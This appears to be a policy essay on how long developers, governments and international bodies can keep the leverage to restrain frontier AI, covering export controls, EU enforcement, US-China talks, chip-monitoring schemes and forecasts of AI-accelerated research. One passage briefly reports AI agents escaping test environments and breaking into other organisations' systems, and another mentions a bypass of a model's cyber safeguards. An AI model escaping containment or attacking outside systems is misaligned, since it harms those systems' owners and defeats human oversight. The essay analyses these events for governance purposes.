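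The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best commercial models with those costing 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and found that the gap in test scores had narrowed remarkably. Their comparison of training budgets, which used model size as a rough substitute, was inconclusive, and that gap may be constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their formula applies to models that learn by trial and error instead of from human text, or to contests in which a slight advantage decides who wins. Cyberattack and defence are such contests. The falling cost of a fixed level of capability is a more solid reason for concern, because it doesn't depend on small developers catching up with large ones.

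### The order of June 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that governments are gaining leverage in some respects. President Trump spent 2025 and early 2026 keeping the federal government out of AI and trying to stop states from regulating it, according to PYMNTS. But on 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework, in which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. However, it provided for a government benchmark to measure when a model becomes dangerous, which a mandatory system would also need, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out.

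Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. This applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials were concerned about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic complied with their directive to suspend access, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

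The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released them more widely only after officials agreed.

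Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, and gives the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, but the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access, and when the public can have it. It does so without explicit authority from Congress and under an unpublished framework.

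The order shows that a government can sometimes act with almost no lead time. The department did not consult other agencies first, according to S&P Global (2026). The order also supports Barnett's view that some political obstacles are reversible, since an administration opposed to regulation began controlling releases within weeks of seeing what the new models could do.

The legal basis is much less secure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not in itself an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that people who send Fable questions receive only answers, not the model's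 weights or code. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model through distillation, but under its own rules, potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

Even if the courts accepted the order, it would cover only part of what Barnett has in mind. It restricted the use of two finished models and left Anthropic free to train their successors. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. No company can do that with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight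 AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

The order also did nothing about foreign developers. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute told Reuters it was unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, warned that limits on American releases could hand Chinese companies a victory. If customers switched to Chinese models, the US government's new power would cover a shrinking share of the market.

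### The European Union's powers

The European Union (EU) has a clearer legal basis but has moved more slowly. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model directly and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Evaluators can ask for access to source code, and developers who refuse face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

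The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion at its recent rate of revenue. Anthropic has committed to spend much more than that on compute, so a single fine probably wouldn't change its training plans, though losing the European market might.

The first major test concerns AI agents that escaped test environments during the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about this in October. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, and some argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings that month at the earliest, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026).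 On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

By then, the enforcement powers had been in effect for four months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed to train a given model falls by more than half in that time. The delay is partly deliberate, because the AI Office prefers to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. That approach may be sensible for incomplete paperwork, but it would be far too slow for a model that had begun to spread.

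### Which states hold which levers

The levers that Barnett's regime needs are in several countries.

| State | Main levers | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Orders to the leading labs; authority over the data centres that hold most of the world's AI chips; export controls | Stop training, or the publication of weights, in other countries |
| China | Orders to its own labs, including on whether they publish weights; control of its data centres; consent to inspection | Restrain American labs |
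| European Union | Evaluation of models offered there; fines; exclusion from a large market | Stop training elsewhere |
| Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea | Supply of chipmaking machines, advanced chips and memory | Recover chips already sold |

China matters partly because it is the only state that can give orders to developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt research and development that never reaches the public, so they control release more than training, as the American order does.

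China's consent to inspection may be even more valuable. Barnett thinks a system of restraint could plausibly start with an agreement between the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. Without an agreement, the United States could halt every training run on its own territory and still not know whether Chinese labs were continuing, and China would have the same problem with American labs. Building such a system gets harder if more countries acquire large data centres or if allies become less willing to follow either power.

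A state can lose the ability to restrain AI because of another state's decision. If a laboratory in either state published the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, people everywhere could copy them within hours, and both governments would lose most of their ability to contain it.

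## What leverage can an international body have, and what must governments build for it first?

A government that restrains its own developers still needs to know what is happening in data centres abroad and have some way to respond. An international body could help with both by sending inspectors whom rival states trust and by settling in advance what members will do about a violation.

### Borrowed leverage

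An international body can do very little by itself. Its inspectors can enter a data centre in the United States or China only if that country's law lets them in. Member states pay its staff, lend it engineers, tell it where the chips are and impose any penalties. Most of its leverage therefore comes from its members, and a large member can take much of it away by withholding money, refusing visas to inspectors or leaving.

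An international body can build a little leverage of its own. After ten years of inspections, it would have experienced staff, records of who owned which chips, and perhaps a reputation for accuracy. Brazil or India would then have more reason to believe its report of a secret training run in China than the same accusation from Washington.

States have reason to lend these powers because restraint lasts longer when more states take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A pause can last much longer only if it covers everyone who could catch up, as is also true of pauses by labs.

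### What exists in late 2026

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and other interested groups, with its first sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can give all 193 UN members the same account of the evidence, which matters most to countries with few experts of their own. But the panel can't demand access to a model, and the dialogue can't impose binding rules.

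A network of national AI safety institutes does more technical work. Nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, founded it with the European Union in November 2024. China was not a founder. Members compare methods of testing models and run joint tests. Any access an institute has to a model before release comes through its own government or an agreement with the developer, so the network adds shared methods but no extra access.

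The United States and China have a newer and more direct arrangement. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to improve crisis communication between their armed forces.

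The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company's test and break into the computers of a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a prompt warning from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But they would have to take the warning on trust, because the channel gives them no right to see the company's records. Washington could pass on only what the company had told it. The channel will therefore work much better if each government first requires its developers to report incidents.

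Neither the U.S. nor China has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The White House has limited where the talks can lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

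In early November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could do more for restraint than the channel, because two governments that use the same tests are more likely to agree that a model is dangerous, and to do so before there is an incident to report.

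Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The account from China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention guardrails. Trump also warned during the visit that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treated as the main news.

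The summit's most specific result concerned armed forces. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An officer who approves a list of targets in two seconds might satisfy the wording, and a rival could not find out. The pledge also does not limit which models either country trains.

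Much of this depends on the two leaders getting on well. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make the stability more durable. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. No international body can currently inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

### An agreement with full powers

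The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would allow both. It sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform in training a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

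DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model with that much compute.

The agreement would also require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site. The threshold is this low because 16 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Few people would wait two years, although linked clusters or better algorithms would shorten the wait.

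An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect that these two could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions on those that refused. Intelligence agencies and police would find the chips. If a country openly broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects in other ways. This design goes about as far as any yet proposed, but the central body would still rely on member governments for nearly all its powers.

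The agreement is weakest against a member that leaves. It lets states keep their chips so that people can keep using AI, and a state that left could use those chips for training again. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could pass the upper limit on training in under three hours. In less than four months, it could complete a run a thousand times as large as the limit. The other members would have to detect this, agree on a response and carry it out in that time. Destroying the chips and the chip factories might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose not to require it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

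They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, until alignment researchers have a several-year record of success. They acknowledge that the halt would give up useful technology, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the alternative is worse, partly because a private company that built superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it.

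Whether the bargain is good depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and how long it would take to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies a halt. Somebody who put the risk at one in a thousand, or who thought AI systems could solve alignment during a one-year pause, would probably want a much milder agreement. Scher and colleagues answer the second view by arguing that early AI systems doing this research may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may not be safe to rely on.

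They wrote in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for the full agreement and suggested reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods would fit the first stage, although the US government has ruled out the full agreement.

### What governments would have to prepare

Barnett, who also co-wrote that agreement, recommends five kinds of preparation: tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, following AI capabilities, and diplomacy. None of them commits a government to restraint, and a government can start on the first four without waiting for a treaty.

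To track AI chips, governments would first need to find out who already owns them, at home and abroad. For the next generation of chips, Barnett suggests a location feature that nobody can switch off, so that a chip works only if its location can be verified. One method is to time the chip's replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Governments would have to find older chips, which would lack the feature, by other means. They could also encourage small buyers to rent compute, which would keep the chips in large data centres.

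A concentrated supply chain makes all of this easier. Inspectors who can watch a few factories know how many chips exist and where each one went first. Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, or at least to limit them to countries likely to accept inspection later.

Governments also need to know when to act. Barnett would require developers to report model capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and would protect employees who report wrongdoing. Governments could go further and station inspectors permanently inside developers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations. After Anthropic's November disclosure, a resident inspector could have asked how large an acceleration the company expected, and how soon. Officials might still struggle to interpret the answer, because test scores are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

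As a diplomatic step, Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. Each government could compare the other's list of sites with its own satellite images. If the lists proved accurate, both would have better information and some evidence of good faith before negotiating anything harder.

### How inspectors could check compliance

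An agreement on training needs answers to several questions, and some are much easier to answer than others.

| Question | Means of answering it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the existing chips? | Sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, satellite images, intelligence, surprise inspections | Available now, but weak against smuggling and secret military sites |
| Where do new chips go? | Monitoring of factories and deliveries; location features | Factory monitoring could start soon; location features have to wait for new chips |
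| Has anyone moved or altered the chips? | Resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Are the chips training a model or running one? | Security features inside chips; separate devices attached to them | Prototypes and demonstrations |
| Does permitted training use approved methods? | Inspectors compare the work with an approved list | Depends on access to developers' code and records |
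| Is anyone doing prohibited research? | Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, intelligence | Available now, but cannot prove that there is no secret project |

The fourth question is the hardest technically. When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips keep exchanging updates to its weights. When people use a finished model, the weights stay fixed, and small groups of chips can answer requests separately. A device that measured traffic between the chips could therefore tell training from use without reading anyone's data. But an operator might disguise the traffic, and Barnett warns that changes in how developers build AI could make the two harder to tell apart.

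Inspectors could also ask an operator to declare everything its chips had computed, then repeat a random sample of the work on a computer they trusted. If 1 per cent of the declared work were false, a sample of 300 pieces would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false piece. To also catch undeclared work, the inspectors would have to know how many chips the operator had and check that the declared work was enough to keep them all busy, so they would still need to answer the first question in the table.

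Verification can work even if no single method is perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time.

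That result depends heavily on the layers being independent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the violator has found one trick that defeats all three technical layers, the chance of escaping rises to almost 4 per cent. A state has far more money for finding such tricks than an ordinary criminal, and it controls the building where the devices are. Baker and colleagues cautioned that engineers had yet to build some of the technology or test it under attack. A year later, Barnett similarly judged that monitoring has to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

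If they had to, governments could manage without these devices by giving inspectors a full view of what every chip was doing, or by disconnecting the chips and letting rivals confirm that they had no power. Full inspection would expose commercial and military secrets, and disconnecting the chips would take away the AI services that people use. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear sites under the START treaties. Better monitoring would therefore mainly reduce the loss of secrets and services, making an agreement easier for governments to accept. It would also help with milder aims, including the slower pace that AI companies asked governments to help arrange in 2026.

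### What preparation is worth

Barnett argues that preparation costs relatively little now and keeps open an option that governments may badly want later. He puts no figures on this, but the argument has a simple form:

value of preparing = (chance of needing restraint) × (loss that restraint would avert) × (increase in its chance of working)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the world will need restraint, that successful restraint would avert a $100 trillion loss, and that preparation raises the chance that restraint works from 10 to 40 per cent. Preparation then has an expected value of 0.20 × 0.30 × $100 trillion = $6 trillion, so governments could spend anything less than that on it and still come out ahead.

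All four inputs are guesses, and the answer changes a lot with them:

| Change to the example | Value of preparing |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The chance of needing restraint is 5% | 1.5 |
| Preparation raises the chance of success only to 15% | 1 |
| Both of these | 0.25 |
| There is only a 50% chance that the preparations are ready in time | 3 |
| The loss is 1,000 | 60 |

Experts disagree too much about the danger of AI for anyone to settle how likely we are to need restraint or how large the loss would be. Governments could learn more about the chance of success by paying one team to hide a training run and another to find it, or by holding a mock inspection at a willing data centre. If the best monitoring devices failed in every trial, an estimate of 40 per cent would be far too high.

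The same formula gives the loss from waiting. If starting a year later meant preparation raised the chance of success to only 30 per cent, the value would fall from 6 to 4. Governments should therefore wait a year only if they expect what they learn, or what they save by starting later, to be worth at least 2.

Preparation might also make an emergency more likely, because developers who believe that governments can stop AI in an emergency may take more risks. In the example, preparation reduces the expected loss from 0.20 × 100 × 0.90 = 18 to 0.20 × 100 × 0.60 = 12. But if false confidence raised the chance of needing restraint from 20 to 30 per cent, the loss with preparation would also be 18, cancelling the benefit. An increase that large seems unlikely while preparation consists mostly of chip registers and inspectors' training, but the risk is a good reason for governments not to advertise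 an ability to stop AI before they have tested it.

### Export controls and rival supply chains

Export controls can weaken the concentration of chip production they are meant to protect. If the United States refuses to sell China advanced chips and the machines to make them, China has a stronger reason to build its own industry. Inspectors would then have to monitor a second supply chain, in a country that had spent years reducing its reliance on its rivals' cooperation.

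There is some evidence of this. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, though as a member of the government that imposed the controls, he had reason to emphasise that gap. The low orders don't prove that the controls caused China's effort, since it might want its own chips anyway.

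Selling China more chips would reduce its need for chip factories but leave more chips in places that American officials can't inspect. Withholding chipmaking machines slows the factories directly, and Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. This suggests keeping strict controls on the machines while selling some chips on condition that they report their location. China might refuse to buy chips that report to a foreign power but might accept chips that report to both governments.

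That offer belongs in the same negotiation as inspections, because each side would be giving up something the other wants. So far the two governments have kept the two subjects separate. The September proposal did not include export controls, and the United States tightened them three days before the Shenzhen summit, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries.

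### Who would accept its authority

Some governments might prefer to start with a coalition of democracies. Its members could agree more quickly, already share intelligence, and include most of the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. But the coalition would leave out China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the members paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

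It could also struggle to persuade countries that belong to neither side. If the states with the best AI told everyone else to stop developing it, India or Saudi Arabia could reasonably suspect them of protecting their lead. A country that suspects this has less reason to report smuggled chips or admit inspectors.

An agreement led by the United States and China would solve the first problem but leave much of the second unsolved. A two-member council would give the other 191 UN members no vote on rules that affected their researchers and data centres. The UN's own bodies have the widest membership but the least power, and the American government opposes giving them more power.

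Governments could have the UN panel assess the evidence of danger and a small council run the inspections. Every participating country could see the inspectors' findings and get access to the AI that remained legal. This would give smaller states some reason to cooperate without giving each of them a veto. But if a country with a large data centre refused to let inspectors in, the council would still have to decide whether to offer it more or threaten it.

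## In what order do developers, governments and international bodies lose their leverage?

Leverage is easiest to pass along if developers lose it first, then governments, then international bodies, because each actor can still help the next. Other orders are possible under different conditions:

| Order | When it would hold |
|---|---|
| Developers, then governments, then international bodies | Rival labs stay close together; training still needs chips that governments can find; states combine their powers in time |
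| Governments before developers | One lab gets far ahead, mostly in secret; officials depend on it or learn of the danger too late |
| All at once | AI takes over AI research, and progress becomes too fast for anyone to build new capacity |
| No fixed order | Actors have lost the will to act but still have the means, so a disaster or an election can restore their leverage |

### Developers first

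Developers will probably lose their leverage first if labs stay close in capability, because a government can still give orders to every lab on its territory. This holds only as long as training a dangerous model takes more chips than anyone can hide.

Past technologies give this order some support. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, examines the politics between the state, firms and researchers in American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In Leung's model, a technology emerges, then spreads as firms commercialise it, and finally the three groups contest control of it. As the technology matures, the state tries to keep firms and researchers from passing knowledge and products to foreign adversaries.

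Leung predicted that AI firms would face tighter laws and more pressure to serve national security, and that researchers would lose political influence. Leung also predicted that the state would increasingly control AI through tools such as export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic seven years later. The prediction about researchers looks weaker, because Coxon's warning helped prompt the September 2026 calls for a slowdown.

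The thesis is less helpful on timing. By Leung's dates, the final phase began 9 years after the start of the commercial phase in aerospace, 10 in cryptography and 21 in biotechnology. AI's commercial phase began in 2013, so the same intervals would put the start of its final phase between 2022 and 2034. States can also lose control again, as the United States did when it gave up most of its export limits on encryption software in 2000. The same could happen with AI, because model weights are as easy to copy as software. Leung's model doesn't include international bodies, so it supports only the first half of this order, from developers to governments.

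### Governments before developers

A lab might keep its leverage longer than a government if automated research took it far ahead of its rivals. If its lead were two years instead of four months, its decisions would matter much more, and officials might not know what it had built.

Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its research for 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Officials who read the assessment therefore can't check METR's conclusions.

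A government with authority over the lab can demand the evidence. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The United States and China can also send police into a data centre. Governments without frontier labs have fewer options. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that companies outside the EU develop most frontier AI, and that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic. Labs may therefore keep their leverage longer than most governments, but lose it before the United States or China does.

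### All at once

Very fast AI progress could make the order irrelevant. Suppose that at the ordinary pace of progress, developers would lose their leverage in 18 months and governments in three years, a gap of 18 months. At double the pace, the gap would be nine months. At ten times the pace, it would be less than eight weeks, which is too little time to set up an inspectorate.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR's researchers reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Faster growth in compute didn't explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

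If AI doubles the overall pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally:

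pace of discovery = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Tripling the pace of discovery with the same compute for experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. If the figure keeps rising as models improve, progress could compound, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

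The estimates behind this are uncertain. METR gave a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration, and Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help outsiders judge whether progress is likely to compound. METR also examined only one lab. Anthropic's lead and leverage are growing if the other labs haven't sped up, but if they have, everyone has less time to act.

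### No fixed order

An actor that has the means to act but not the will can regain its leverage suddenly. CFG thinks meaningful international cooperation might become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to act together.

But a disaster restores only officials' will to act. Within days, they could order American labs to stop, but if nobody had registered the country's chips, they would have to start looking for the chips.

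Elections can also restore the will to act, though they may not come at the right time. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms may make federal legislation more likely, but the next president won't take office until January 2029.

### Whether an international body can outlast its members

If an international body gets its leverage from states, it can't keep that leverage long after they lose theirs. Its inspectors can't enter a data centre that the host government can't find. The body may lose its leverage before some of its members do. Suppose the United States can control the chips on its territory until 2031, but China can control the chips on its territory only until 2029. An agreement that needs both countries to control their chips would fail in 2029, two years before the United States lost control of its own.

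The powers that states can lend an international body may be worth more together than separately. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, and a joint pause with China perhaps a couple of years. If only a delay of a year or more would matter, neither government has enough leverage alone, but the two have enough together. An international body could therefore still be useful after each member had lost its leverage alone, but not after the members had lost control of their own data centres.

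A body with treaty rights and assets of its own might keep its leverage longer. For example, a treaty could require every new AI chip to stop working unless it receives a fresh digital licence each month. An international agency would issue the licences from several countries, and an endowment would pay its staff for ten years. If the American government later wanted to resume dangerous training, the agency could refuse the licences, and the chips would stop within a month. The government would then have to seize the licensing system, bypass the licence check or build other chips. If that took three years, the agency would keep its leverage for three years after the government stopped cooperating.

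The agency could not survive a technical loss of control in the same way. If somebody published a dangerous model that ran on older, unlicensed chips, the agency would be as powerless as its members. Its assets would also have to be in some country. The International Atomic Energy Agency stores its reserve of uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, whose government could block access to it.

### The last window can be the first one missed

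An actor's closing date doesn't show how soon work has to begin. That also depends on lead time:

latest starting date = closing date − lead time

The table applies this to made-up figures, in years from today. The last column halves the time until each window closes but keeps the lead times the same.

| Actor | Window closes | Lead time | Latest start | Latest start if AI progress doubles in speed |
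|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1.5 | 0.25 | In 1.25 years | In 0.5 years |
| Governments | 3 | 1.5 | In 1.5 years | Today |
| International body | 3 | 4 | 1 year ago | 2.5 years ago |

Developers lose their leverage first, but they have 15 months to start work. Work on the international body is already a year late, even though the body keeps its leverage twice as long as developers do.

Lead times probably won't shrink as fast as AI improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions hardly speed up. If events had moved ten times as fast in the twentieth century, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Institutions also have fixed schedules. Even during the COVID pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration had to give at least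 15 days' notice of a meeting about approving a vaccine for emergency use. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass.

AI advisers could help officials work faster, but officials would still need time to think, and the rules would still require notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that some solutions are feasible only if people work on them before AI takes over research. Their examples include agreements to share power and reforms to slow-moving institutions.

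A late start can still be worthwhile because it is uncertain when each window will close. If the international body's window is equally likely to close in one, three or five years, a body that takes four years to build has a one-in-three chance of being ready. Its supporters could improve those odds by starting with a smaller body, perhaps a few inspectors working in two countries, or by persuading developers or governments to hold AI back for longer. In the table's example they need to gain a year, and a pause by one lab with a four-month lead would provide only a third of that.

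### What the forecasts of November 2026 imply

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

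They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |

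The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on data from Anthropic. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. By November the group calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance.

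Others also expect very fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

Suppose governments lose their leverage at the end of 2027, about 13 months after the start of December 2026. A chip inspectorate that took 18 months to set up, if started then, would be five months late, and a law that took as long as the AI Act would be nearly two years late. Governments could still issue orders like the one in June. But a superhuman AI researcher might not end their leverage at once, since they could still shut down the computers it ran on. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, which would make an American shutdown much less effective.

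Governments may also find out late that a deadline has moved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but judged that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. More than three months later, in early November, Anthropic still said in its filing only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed that threshold.

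### Reasons to expect slower effects

AI can improve much faster than society changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. For example, a hospital with an excellent AI doctor still has to settle who is liable for mistakes, retrain staff and persuade patients. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

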